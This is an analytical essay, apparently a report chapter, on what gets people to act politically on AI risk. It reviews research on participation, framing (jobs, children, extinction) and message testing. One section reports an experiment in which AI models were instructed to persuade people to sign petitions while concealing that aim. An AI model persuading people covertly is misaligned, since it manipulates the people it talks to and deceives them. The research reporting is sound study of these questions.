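Some people can't take part because they lack the resources. *Beyond SES* (Brady, Verba and Schlozman, 1995) lists these as time, money and civic skills, meaning the ability to communicate and organise. People learn some of these skills early in life and others later, at work, in organisations, and in churches and synagogues. Someone who has chaired a parish committee has practised most of the skills a campaign needs from a local leader. As Rosenstone and Hansen observed, people who can pay for a cleaner or a babysitter free up hours for politics, and a car makes it easier to get to a rally or a school board meeting.

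The sociologist Doug McAdam's study of Freedom Summer shows how much free time can matter. In 1964 the project took volunteers to Mississippi to help Black residents register to vote. The textbook chapter *Micromobilization* reports that only 22% of the volunteers had full-time jobs, and 70% of those were teachers with the summer off. Fewer than 10% were married, and 2% were parents. McAdam calls this freedom from other obligations "biographical availability". Freedom Summer was an extreme case because it took a whole summer and carried a real risk of violence. The same limits would not apply to a phone call. The chapter's writer used to travel to distant demonstrations and get arrested, but with two young daughters, switched to calling and emailing members of Congress.

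Parents are among the people most worried about what AI does to children, but a campaign that offers only marches and evening meetings will lose many of the parents it has already persuaded. Jobs need not be an obstacle if they fit the cause. Clergy, for example, were among the most active members of the 1980s sanctuary movement, which sheltered Central American refugees in churches.

Freedom Summer also suggests that recruits usually come from existing organisations. About 90% of the volunteers had already been active in a civil rights group or some other civic, religious or political organisation, a higher share than among people who signed up but did not go. According to *Micromobilization*, friends matter mainly because they make it rewarding to come and embarrassing not to, and less because of the information they pass on. *The Missing Link in the Diffusion of Protest* (Walgrave and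 Wouters, 2014) describes wide agreement among scholars that such personal networks are central to who takes part.

Activists ask the people they know to take part, and those people tend to be educated and already political. A movement can therefore grow for years without reaching someone like Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver. Schlozman, Verba and Brady report that the evidence does not support the idea that either the internet or social movements will make political participation more equal, though audiences regularly suggest both to them. Activists can reach beyond their own contacts by recruiting an existing group as a whole. The Montgomery bus boycott of 1955 drew on Black churches that already had ministers, finance committees and regular meetings, and local clergy turned all of these over to the movement.

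### Anger, belonging and a chance of winning

Some people who have time and are invited to take part still decline. A 2008 meta-analysis (a statistical combination of many earlier studies) by the psychologists Martijn van Zomeren, Tom Postmes and Russell Spears tested three explanations for why people act: they feel an injustice, they identify with the group that suffers it, and they believe that acting can change the outcome (a belief called efficacy). Van Stekelenburg and Klandermans report that the analysis supported all three.

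Being angry or indignant that one's group gets less than it should influenced action more than simply knowing it. This fits the weak link between AI forecasts and political priorities, because a person can think extinction is likely without feeling that anyone has wronged her. In a study of migrants, people who felt able to make a difference were angrier and less afraid. Anger encouraged them to take part in collective action, while fear discouraged it. A campaigner who frightens people about AI without giving them anyone to hold responsible may therefore make them less active.

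Identity is the hardest of the three to supply. Klandermans's *How Group Identification Helps to Overcome the Dilemma of Collective Action* reports that people over 55 who identified strongly with the elderly were more likely to take part in unions for the elderly, and it describes a similar pattern among South Africans in peaceful protests. People worried about AI have no such group in common, because existential risk threatens all of humanity and leaves nobody outside the group except perhaps the companies. Screenwriters and drivers do have occupations to identify with, and neighbours can acquire an identity almost overnight. A planned data centre could easily make people conscious of belonging to a neighbourhood they had barely thought about, as a planned waste incinerator can in Klandermans's example.

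Theusch lacks efficacy, since he said there was nothing he could do to control AI. Research on efficacy also casts doubt on whether people weigh the P in Riker and Ordeshook's formula. One study in van Stekelenburg and Klandermans's review found that people's willingness to protest depended on whether they thought the group could succeed, rather than on how much difference they thought they would personally make. If that is right, Ruth considers whether the campaign can win instead of doing the sum in the table, and a one in 100 million chance of being decisive doesn't put her off.

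Most of this research is correlational, as van Stekelenburg and Klandermans warn. People who feel that protest works may be more likely to join groups, or they may feel that way because they joined. Experiments on persuasion can separate the two possibilities better than surveys of activists can. Some evidence also comes from a study that interviewed the same people twice. Pride in a successful action strengthened their belief that acting works, which made them readier to act again, and anger after a failure also led to further action. If the same happens in American towns, the residents who won data-centre votes in November will be easier to recruit next time than people who have only told a pollster they are worried.

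## Does changing people's minds lead them to act?

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people who agree more strongly are more likely to act, as many campaigns assume. AI models talked to people in Britain about real petitions. The conversations changed some opinions and produced many more signatures, but the versions that changed opinions most were no better at getting people to sign.

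### What counted as signing

The researchers, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran one experiment in September 2025 and another in March 2026. They preregistered both, committing to their main analyses in advance. They collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

Each participant first rated a petition and the organisation behind it on a seven-point scale. The petitions covered subjects such as nuclear war, voting reform, child poverty and the treatment of mother pigs. Participants then exchanged typed messages with an AI model for about seven minutes. For roughly four in five of them, the model had instructions to persuade them to sign without revealing that aim. The rest, a control group, discussed a neutral topic such as recycling or artificial sweeteners.

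Afterwards the researchers asked everyone whether they wanted to sign. Those who said yes then had to go to a separate page, type in their full name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organisation, and click the button. They could give up at any point, and the researchers counted only those who finished.

The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 points in the second. It is hard to say why the second effect was larger, because that study used a different mix of models, strategies and petitions. The conversations also increased donations, though the sums were tiny. In the first study, people gave the organisation an average of 8p more out of a bonus of between 50p and £4.

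Some of the increase may have come from the request rather than the arguments, and the experiments can't separate the two. A model trying to get a signature presumably asked for one, perhaps several times, whereas nobody asked the control group until the conversation ended. An invitation may have a large effect by itself, since many sympathisers at Three Mile Island had never received one.

### Facts changed opinions more than they produced signatures

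The first study had 15 versions of the persuasive conversation, made by combining five AI models with three kinds of instructions. The researchers calculated how much each version raised support for the petition and how much it raised signing, then checked whether the versions that raised support more also raised signing more. The second study repeated this check with eight persuasion strategies.

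| Result | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in signing, all persuasive conversations | 12.8 points | 19.7 points |
| Increase in signing, facts about the issue | 12 points | 16.2 points |
| Increase in signing, comparison strategies | 13 points | 20 points |
| Correlation between effect on support and effect on signing | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Correlation between how much people said they learned and effect on support | 0.87 | 0.85 |
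| Correlation between how much people said they learned and effect on signing | −0.15 | −0.16 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the two effects rose together perfectly, and 0 would mean no straight-line relationship. Neither correlation, 0.05 or 0.18, was statistically distinguishable from zero. These figures compare versions of a conversation, so a person's opinion may still have a bearing on whether she signs.

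The correlations are also weaker evidence than they look, because they compare only 15 and 8 versions. A standard calculation gives 95% confidence intervals of roughly −0.47 to 0.55 and −0.60 to 0.79, so a fairly strong link could have gone undetected. The eight strategies also had similar effects on signing, which makes a correlation harder to detect.

The results on information are more convincing because they compare large groups of people directly and the same pattern appeared twice. In the first study, instructing the models to give facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a random mix of other instructions, but both raised signing by almost the same amount.

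In the second study, each strategy had about 1,000 participants. Facts about the issue changed opinions most but raised signing least, by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when, where and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and leading them through increasingly specific commitments raised it by 20.6. The other single strategies appealed to emotion, identity, the regret people might feel if they did nothing, or evidence that individual acts make a difference. A combined strategy, which let the model choose among all of these, raised signing most, by 23.7 points.

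Facts are still useful to campaigners, since they raised signing by 16.2 points, a large effect. But every strategy raised signing by about as much as the facts did or more, even those that didn't measurably change opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore suggest that the choice of technique may matter less than getting people into the conversation.

It is a little odd that planning worked, because people could sign within minutes and had hardly anything to plan. A plan ought to help more with a march three weeks away, for which Ruth, the invented bookkeeper, would have to arrange a lift and childcare. The experiments did not test any act like that.

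Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signing rose mostly among those who had. Supporters had less room to move up the seven-point scale, but a further check indicated that this did not explain the difference. This analysis was exploratory, so it deserves less confidence than the overall effect on signing, but the pattern is plausible because people who already want a change may need only a reason to act today.

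It's hard to know how far the results apply to campaigns about AI. The participants were paid for their attention, and few people would choose to spend seven minutes discussing a petition with a chatbot. Signing took little effort. None of the ten petitions was about existential risk from AI, and the closest was one from Liberty, a civil liberties group, against facial recognition. The models also hid their purpose, which an honest campaign could not do, and people might sign less readily if they knew a chatbot was designed to persuade them.

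The researchers measured signing straight after the conversation, so they could not tell whether the signers did anything else. Some changes of opinion last. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier British experiment, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect on attitudes remained after a month.

### How much of an intention survives

Psychologists had already studied a similar gap, between what people intend to do and what they do. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, combined 47 experiments that had strengthened people's intentions. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. If both follow a bell curve, the average person in the treated group had stronger intentions than about 75% of the untreated group, but scored higher on behaviour than only about 64%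 of them.

So changing people's intentions does change their behaviour, but by less. *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) reports that experiments with larger effects on intention tended to have larger effects on behaviour, with a correlation of 0.57. It also describes a review of 87 programmes that had changed people's attitudes by an average of 0.47 standard deviations and their behaviour by 0.38. Taken at face value, these results contradict the petition experiments.

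The reviews and the petition experiments may be compatible, because they compare different things. The reviews cover very different programmes, some much more effective than others, while the experiments compared variations on one short conversation. Much of the older research also concerned health, where people benefit only if they act themselves, so they cannot free-ride. Attitudes may therefore lead to action less often in politics, though neither review tested this.

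Research on climate campaigns shows how much stated intentions can overstate action. Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026), in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, tested 17 messages and exercises on 31,324 Americans. In the group that saw none of them, 65% committed to attending events such as climate marches and 68% to supporting climate-friendly politicians. When the researchers offered to deliver a letter to each person's representative, 41% wrote one. A campaign could expect a far lower rate from strangers, because these people were already taking part in a study and had the letter form in front of them.

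The most effective message also depended on the action. Presenting environmental protection as patriotic increased letter writing the most, from 41% to about 47%. An appeal to keep America's natural treasures pure worked best for donations. Stories of successful campaigns, combined with a reminder that taking part feels good, worked best for the broader measure of raising public awareness. A campaign that chooses its message by asking people whether they would march could easily choose the wrong one for getting them to write letters.

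Messages may not get people to take harder actions. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues tested climate messages in 63 countries. None of the messages led people to do more of an effortful tree-planting task, and several led them to do less.

Researchers disagree about whether intentions are still worth measuring. In *Expressing intentions is not climate action*, Dablander, Lange and colleagues (2025) criticised *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, an online study of nearly 8,000 people, for measuring only what people meant to do. They pointed to a survey in which 52% of almost 16,000 young people said they would join protests. From their own experience at protests, they estimated that actual attendance was at least a thousand times lower. They had no count to support this estimate, but even if attendance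 was much higher than they thought, the gap between intention and action would still be very large.

In *Reply to Dablander et al*, Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025) argued that changing behaviour is a key goal of such research but not the only valid one. This is reasonable for early research, because a survey can cheaply rule out messages that people dislike. The argument is much weaker for a campaign that needs 500 people to gather outside an office on a particular Saturday.

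Arguments sometimes lead to action when people hear them repeatedly. *Mobilising climate action with moral appeals in a smartphone-based 8-week field experiment* reports that people who received moral arguments through an app recorded civic and political acts at a 34% higher rate than a control group that received none. On average, they logged at least one such act on 18 of the 56 days, compared with 16 days for the control group. But participants reported their own acts, which included looking up information and talking to others about climate change.

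### Phone calls and voting plans

Turnout experiments avoid the problem of self-reporting, because official records show who voted. Gerber and Green (2017) review this research, which compares different messages and ways of delivering them, such as doorstep conversations, phone calls and mail. Most of it studies people who can vote but might not, and getting them to vote is more like activating sympathisers than converting opponents.

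In *Do You Have a Voting Plan?*, Nickerson and Rogers (2010) cite an analysis of 28 experiments in which a completed call from a commercial phone bank raised voter turnout by an average of only one percentage point. They then tested whether adding a few questions could make the call more effective.

Their experiment covered 287,228 registered Democrats in Pennsylvania before the 2008 presidential primary. They left out people who voted regularly in primaries, since a call could hardly make them more likely to vote. One group received a standard call reminding them of the election and their duty to vote. Callers gave a second group the same reminder and also asked whether they intended to vote. With a third group, callers did both and then asked what time they planned to vote, where they would be coming from, and what they would be doing just before. Most of the sample received no call.

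The planning questions raised turnout by 4.1 points among the people the callers reached. The standard call had no detectable effect, and asking only about intentions had an effect of 2 points that was too uncertain to rely on. *Nudging Turnout* (Goldstein, Imai and colleagues, 2008) had found that asking people whether they intended to vote raised turnout when they were asked shortly before the election, but not when they were asked long before it.

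The planning questions raised turnout by 9.1 points in homes with one eligible voter and had no effect in homes with two or three. Nickerson and Rogers, who had not expected this, suggested that people who live with other voters already talk about when they will go. People in one-voter homes more often answered "do not know" to the planning questions, which supports this explanation. An AI campaign might get more from planning calls to isolated sympathisers than from calls to members of an active local group.

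The 4.1-point estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8 to 7.4, and few later experiments have reproduced the finding. Callers reached only 23% of the people on the planning list, so the increase across the whole list was 0.9 points. A campaign that tried to call 1,000 such people would gain about nine votes.

There is less evidence here on whether conversations with strangers change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI models changed political attitudes more than human experts did, including professional canvassers. But canvassers normally work face to face and had to type in the experiment, so it doesn't show how persuasive they would be on a doorstep.

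### Activists who joined before they agreed

All of this research asks whether opinions lead to action, but the sociologist Ziad Munson found that action often comes first. For his book *The Making of Pro-Life Activists*, he collected life histories of 82 American anti-abortion activists. According to *The Accidental Activists*, Shields's review of the book, about half of them had been ambivalent about abortion or in favour of abortion rights before they took part. Only 13% had contacted an organisation because of strong moral convictions they already held.

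Most of the rest came because of somebody they knew. One woman first attended a hearing on abortion because her doctor, whom she trusted, urged her to go. Others went along with friends, neighbours or relatives, sometimes without knowing what the event was about. Munson said in Lehigh University's *From a social outing to pro-life mobilization* that people usually developed their beliefs only after this first contact. About one in five found their religious faith during or after joining the movement.

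The activists were describing events from years earlier, and some may have exaggerated how much they had changed, as converts often do. The life histories also come from people who stayed involved. If 100 unconvinced people went to a meeting with a friend and five became activists, Munson's sample would include some of the five and none of the other 95. So the study shows that people can become committed after joining, but not how often an invitation has that effect.

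Munson's findings are consistent with the result that petition signing rose mostly among existing supporters. A chatbot could offer people no reason to sign besides the cause itself, so those who disliked the cause had no reason to sign. A friend can also offer company, or make it awkward to refuse. AI groups could copy this by asking members to bring someone to a meeting, whether or not that person has a view on AI. This would probably work less well for them than for the anti-abortion movement, which could draw on churches and had far more members to invite people.

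### Converting opponents and activating sympathisers

A campaign can change opponents' minds without getting sympathisers to act, or get sympathisers to act without changing opponents' minds. Suppose a campaign sends a factual leaflet to 1,000 people who oppose new rules on AI, and 50 of them change their minds but do nothing more. It also calls 1,000 people who already support the rules and helps each plan a letter to Congress, which produces 50 extra letters but changes no one's opinion. If the campaign judged its work only by a poll, it would conclude that the leaflet worked and the calls failed, but if it only counted letters, it would conclude the opposite.

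To test conversion, a campaign should pick people who disagree or are undecided, show its message to a random half, and survey both halves about a month later. To test activation, it should pick people who already agree, contact a random half, and count the actions each half takes. The total number of signatures on a petition measures neither, because many signers might have signed anyway.

Whether a campaign should put more effort into persuading opponents or mobilising supporters depends on its goal. In a local vote on a data centre, persuading a regular voter to switch sides improves the margin by two votes, while getting a supporter to the polls improves it by one. But a campaign that wants letters to Congress gains nothing directly from a convert who never writes. Supporters may also be easier to find. Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Loh and Ren*, argue that mobilising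 the majority who believe in climate change may achieve more than trying to convert the roughly 14% of Americans who deny it. Most Americans already want more regulation of AI, so the same argument seems to favour mobilising supporters of regulation.

It is hard to decide who counts as a sympathiser. In the petition experiments, supporters were people who already agreed with the specific petition. Ruth is worried about AI, but she might rate her support for a worldwide ban on superintelligence at only four out of seven. Helping her plan a letter in favour of the ban would then be premature, and she may first need the factual arguments, which did least to get people to sign. She might already rate a rule protecting children from chatbots at seven out of seven, in which case the campaign could go straight to asking her when she will write in support of it.

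## Which messages about AI make people willing to act?

To persuade Ruth, the invented bookkeeper from Ohio, to sign a petition for safety tests on AI models, a campaign could tell her that AI may take her job, that it may harm her son, or that it may kill everyone. The petition would be the same each time, but the frame, which is the aspect of the issue that the message puts first, would differ. AI campaigners disagree about whether to lead with extinction or with harms that people can already see.

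### Jobs and children ranked highest in a test of 18 messages

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to compare 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

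This method, called maximum difference scaling or MaxDiff, stops people from rating everything as important. The researchers wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative, but they measured only stated preferences between messages, not whether anyone took action.

Messages about jobs ranked first, and those about children also did well. The three messages about children had similar scores, which suggests that the theme worked regardless of wording. Messages about weapons had modest scores. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as least persuasive, and existential risk had the lowest average score.

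The abstract calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", and the summary in the Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* repeats this. But in the paper's detailed results, existential risk came last or second to last in most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, and it wasn't near the top in any group.

The four authors work for the Seismic Foundation (which studies public opinion on AI), the campaign agency Blue State, and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They want to mobilise the public, and they presented the test as validation of advice they had drawn from earlier research, so there is reason to look closely at which conclusions the ranking can support.

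MaxDiff scores don't measure how many more people would act after seeing a message. Each score compares a message with the other 17, and the test had no control group that was shown nothing. Two messages can therefore have very different scores even if they would move almost the same number of people to act. Suppose the jobs message would get 31 people in 1,000 to sign a petition and the extinction message would get 30. If most people found the jobs message slightly more compelling, it would win most of the comparisons and score much higher.

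Averages can also hide a message's effect on the people a campaign most needs. Suppose an extinction message repels 950 people in 1,000 but alarms the other 50 so much that they spend their weekends campaigning, while a jobs message mildly pleases everyone but leads no one to act. The jobs message would have a much better average, but a group looking for organisers would be better off with the extinction message.

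Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a theme. One mental health message, about an AI that was a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt what was real, did badly enough to pull down the whole theme's average. Without it, the average was zero, meaning people picked the other two messages as best about as often as worst. Three different messages about extinction might likewise have done better or worse.

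In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs, the winning theme, but rarely connected the threat to politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position, so a warning about AI might lead them to sign up for an evening course, which doesn't help a campaign.

A trial by Social Change Lab, which researches protest movements, came closer to measuring behaviour. When seeking funding for it, the group argued that virtually no empirical research existed on how to mobilise people around AI governance. In March 2026 it reported results from 3,467 British adults who had read about different harms. On its index of willingness to act, environmental damage scored highest with 100 points, job losses scored 58, and extinction scored lowest with 14.

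By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. That figure combines all participants, so it doesn't show which harm led people to sign. But extinction ranked at the bottom in two tests conducted in different countries with different methods. The top-ranked harms were less consistent, partly because the American test did not include the environment.

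### Why extinction may be a bad way to start

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. When reminded of death, people become defensive and hold more tightly to what they already believe. They underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast of very rapid AI progress feels unrealistic. They also engage more with information that relates to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. On this account, the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* catches people's attention and then makes them dismiss the message.

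The paper acknowledges that it has no direct experimental evidence of these mechanisms in messages about AI. Fear of nuclear war did mobilise people in the 1980s, which seems to count against its argument. The paper's explanation is that the public had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many people remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. If this explanation is right, warnings about AI could become more effective after a disaster that people can picture.

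The reasons people give for rejecting the warning that AI could cause human extinction are only partly about whether it is true. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorted the reasons people gave for disagreeing. The most common was that other priorities mattered more, an answer the statement encouraged by naming pandemics and nuclear war. Roughly a quarter of those who disagreed rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, though only 2.9% of responses called the fear science fiction. Few people would write that they were avoiding thoughts of death, but many seem to have objected to ranking AI so high among priorities, which is a matter of salience.

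Telling people that the danger from AI is near may not make them much more willing to act. Menon and Zhang tested whether information about how soon AI would arrive changed people's attitudes, and ScienceBlog reports that nearness in time "didn't translate into urgency". They studied automation, not extinction, but the result is evidence against simply replacing "one day" with "by 2030". People may need a connection to their own lives. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, published a political argument for a similar approach, in which campaigners present AI as something that affects people's material lives. It holds that campaigners will lose unless they build grassroots power.

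Parents can imagine losing a child far more easily than losing civilisation, and internet searches fit this explanation. Searches for "AI extinction" rose briefly after the 2023 statement and hardly at all around that year's government summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Searches for "AI suicide" rose much more in August 2025, when newspapers reported the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had confided in a chatbot. Searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time.

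But searching isn't a political act, and the rise in searches followed a news story that no campaign could have planned. Trippenbach and colleagues also treat the lack of a mass movement after three years of extinction warnings as evidence that the extinction frame fails. By that standard, the jobs frame had failed too, since well over half of the people in Seismic's 2025 survey were worried about AI's effect on employment and had not formed a mass movement either.

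### Did concern about losing control fall from 67% to 36%?

Critics of the extinction frame sometimes add that it has backfired. They say public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, and they attribute the figures to the Seismic Foundation.

Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland) in June 2025. A single survey can't show a change over two years, so the 67% must come from an earlier one. The fall is real only if both surveys asked comparable people the same question.

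Trippenbach and Scala, who both work at Seismic, describe the trend differently. Their paper cites the 2025 survey and a 2023 British government survey as evidence that concern about loss of control held steady at around 60%. The 67% and the 36% are probably answers to different questions, since answers to the same question can't have both halved and held steady. Asking "How concerned are you that people could lose control of AI?" normally produces a much higher figure than asking people to pick their main worries from a list.

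A campaign should therefore not quote the two figures as a trend unless someone can show that the questions matched. Even a real fall would not show that extinction warnings caused it, since people were also getting used to chatbots in those two years. In any case, most Americans in CBS News' 2026 poll were worried about loss of control.

### The case for talking about extinction anyway

Some campaigners think they must talk about extinction, even though it is a hard message, because other messages would win support for the wrong policies. Noah Wilson, who calls for a mainstream global movement, argues that competition will stop AI companies from slowing down on their own, so the public has to force governments to agree on an international slowdown. Someone who joins over lost jobs may want better unemployment pay, and someone who joins over children using chatbots may want age checks. A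 government could introduce both without stopping any company from building an AI system that nobody can control.

Trippenbach and colleagues reply that some rules would help with both kinds of harm. After a suicide linked to a chatbot, legislators might require safety tests before release, independent audits, liability for developers and protection for whistleblowers, which would also help against a more dangerous model. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this to how air quality, biodiversity and energy security became parts of one cause, "the environment". They also concede that campaigns could get no further than parental controls and content warnings.

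The frame matters less here than the demand that follows it. The campaign chooses that demand, so it can end a leaflet about Ruth's job by asking for safety tests before AI systems are released. It is unclear whether she would sign, or put the leaflet down on noticing that the tests would do nothing for her job.

Another argument is that candour earns trust. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, by Andrew Ng, provides some support. Ng, a computer scientist who opposes state laws that limit AI development, wrote that he respects the honesty of people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He objected to organisations that survey the public to find whatever messages will turn people against AI.

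So opponents can use message testing itself as evidence of bad faith. If a group's founders mainly fear extinction but its adverts mention only electricity bills, a journalist can make the group look dishonest even if every advert is accurate. But Ng was never going to support these campaigns, so his reaction is a poor guide to how much a worried parent would mind. A group can also lead with jobs and still be candid, as long as it doesn't hide its fear of extinction and, for example, states it plainly on its website.

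### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harms?

People who work on discrimination, fraud or surveillance have objected to the extinction frame for a different reason. A law professor writing in Undark, a science magazine, suggested that a public fixation on extinction would benefit the AI industry, because people who worry about a future superintelligence may stop asking what a company's product is doing to them today.

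In *Existential Risk Narratives About Artificial Intelligence Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether warnings of an AI catastrophe make people less concerned about AI's present harms. They showed different accounts of AI to more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States, according to SciTechDaily's *Today's AI Risks Are Scarier Than Doomsday Predictions, Study Finds* (2025). Accounts of catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about bias, misinformation or job losses. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* reports that the present dangers worried people more overall. Gilardi concluded in a University of Zurich release that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

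This is good evidence that one worry doesn't push out another in a reader's mind. It doesn't show whether the same is true in a legislature, where a committee that spends its hearings on superintelligence has fewer left for hiring software. The experiment also measured concern, not action, and someone who worries about two issues may only have time to act on one.

### A talk about extinction at Harvard

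Listening to a full argument that AI could cause human extinction can change what people believe. On 11 March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard University based on his book. He then spent about 35 minutes in conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, before taking questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the audience's views before and after the event.

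About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. They chose one of seven bands for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%. The mean, calculated from band midpoints, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered their estimate | Average change |
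|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The median makes the change look larger than it was. Of the 89 people, 61% gave the same answer both times, but a median can jump a whole band when a few people near the middle change their answers. The larger shifts among people who hadn't heard the case for extinction risk are encouraging for campaigners who want to explain it to newcomers, but that group had only 15 people, nine of whom changed their answers.

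The attendees had also chosen to spend an evening at a talk with a frightening title. Before it began, their estimates were already far higher than the 5% median among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The study had no comparison group that heard a different talk, and some attendees may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who was one of the study's two authors.

The Harvard surveys measured people's beliefs but not whether they acted on them, and in The Argument's poll, beliefs about extinction had little connection to political priorities. The share of the Harvard audience who agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, but 70% of American voters had already agreed with the same sentence in July 2023. An evening that raises someone's estimate of the risk from 50% to 70% may not change what they do.

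### Giving people something to do about it

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compared warnings from AI researchers to Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison explains why the number alarms people outside the laboratories. However, it leaves out the main difficulty for campaigners, which is that people have no obvious way to avoid the risk from AI, whereas a passenger can get off the plane.

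The communication scholar Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, a theory of how people respond to frightening messages, predicts that people will act on a threat if they believe a remedy works and feel able to carry it out. Otherwise, they try to control their fear, for example by avoiding the subject. Researchers built the theory largely around health behaviors such as quitting smoking, which a person can do alone, but a call to Congress about AI helps only if enough other people call too.

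Suppose one message tells a voter only that AI could kill everyone, and another adds that a congressional committee will vote on safety tests next month, that her representative is a member, and that calling his office takes three minutes. The second message gives her something to do and a reason to think it could matter.

Extinction is harder than most themes to pair with an action that seems both feasible and adequate. Ruth can make a phone call, but that looks tiny beside the death of everyone, and a remedy that looks big enough, such as an international treaty, seems far beyond her reach. A rule about chatbots for children is proportionate to the problem it addresses. Extinction may therefore score badly partly because its remedies seem inadequate, and not only because the subject is remote. The published rankings of themes don't separate these explanations. Robin Sloan joined the march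 to Stop the AI Race because it had one precise demand, which suggests that the remedy can matter a lot to at least some people.

### Who delivers the warning

In September 2026, an extinction warning from Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, went viral. Fortune (2026) took the response from more than 100 million accounts on X, and from Senators Bernie Sanders and Ted Cruz, as a sign that politicians could now discuss the risk of extinction without harming their careers.

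The timing of Coxon's message may have mattered more than his standing as an insider. He knew the work and had given up his job, so people had a reason to think he meant it. But Geoffrey Hinton, a far more eminent researcher, had left Google with a warning in May 2023 and had less political impact. Fortune points out that this was five months after the launch of ChatGPT, when AI mostly astonished people. By the time Coxon spoke, AI agents had broken into real companies and data centres had become a political issue. Reaching a large audience also didn't make AI a voting issue, since only 1% of voters told Cygnal in November that it had driven their choice.

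Other groups are reaching people through online creators they already follow. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described AI-safety campaigners sponsoring social media posts and working with influencers such as the author and YouTube presenter Hank Green. One eight-week fellowship supported experienced creators, including former climate activists and one who had recently switched from BookTok, the part of TikTok about books. They had to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society, such as workplace automation, even though the campaign's organisers fear superintelligence.

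Famous messengers may have less influence than people the audience already knows. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research going back to the 1940s in which voters were influenced mainly by conversations with respected people in their own communities. For Ruth, that might be her son's teacher or the owner of the building firm. Neither is likely to start by talking about the end of the world, so the choice of messenger partly determines how the message is framed.

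### How to test a message properly

To compare messages fairly, researchers would randomly assign people to read one message or none, then give everyone the same petition and count the completed signatures. If people who read about jobs sign a petition for safety tests before release as often as people who read about extinction, there is much less reason to fear that a message about jobs wins support for the wrong policy. That fear is justified if they sign only petitions about jobs.

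To find out whether extinction messages are less effective because extinction seems remote or because they offer no remedy, researchers could test four messages: jobs alone, jobs with a remedy, extinction alone, and extinction with a remedy. The petition experiments with chatbots found differences of only a few percentage points between most persuasion strategies, so the groups would have to be large. If 10% of people signed after one message and 12% after another, researchers would need about 3,800 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. That makes 19,000 people across the four message groups and a control group that sees no message.

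Most message tests are far smaller. Social Change Lab posted a plan on Manifund for a trial of about 1,600 people split across eight conditions, or at most 200 in each. With groups of that size, a trial could reliably detect a doubling in the share of people who sign, from 10% to 20%, but would usually miss smaller effects. Social Change Lab eventually ran a larger trial.

Campaigns can reduce the cost of testing messages by using their own audiences. In *Tell, don't ask*, Shreedhar (2026) describes working with the climate group Extinction Rebellion to design a social media campaign and test which of its messages worked best. An AI group could run a similar test by sending different emails to random parts of its mailing list, although people on the list already agree with it. Adverts reach strangers, but the platform may show each version to the people most likely to click on it. Unless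 the campaign controls who sees each version, the groups won't be comparable.

Researchers could test the claim about candour in the same experiment. Three months later, they would tell everyone who signed that the group's founders mainly fear extinction, and ask them to take a second action, such as attending a meeting. If people recruited with the message about jobs drop out at a much higher rate than those recruited with the message about extinction, the group would know roughly how many supporters it had lost through its choice of headline.

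## Who worries about AI, and through which groups can they be reached?

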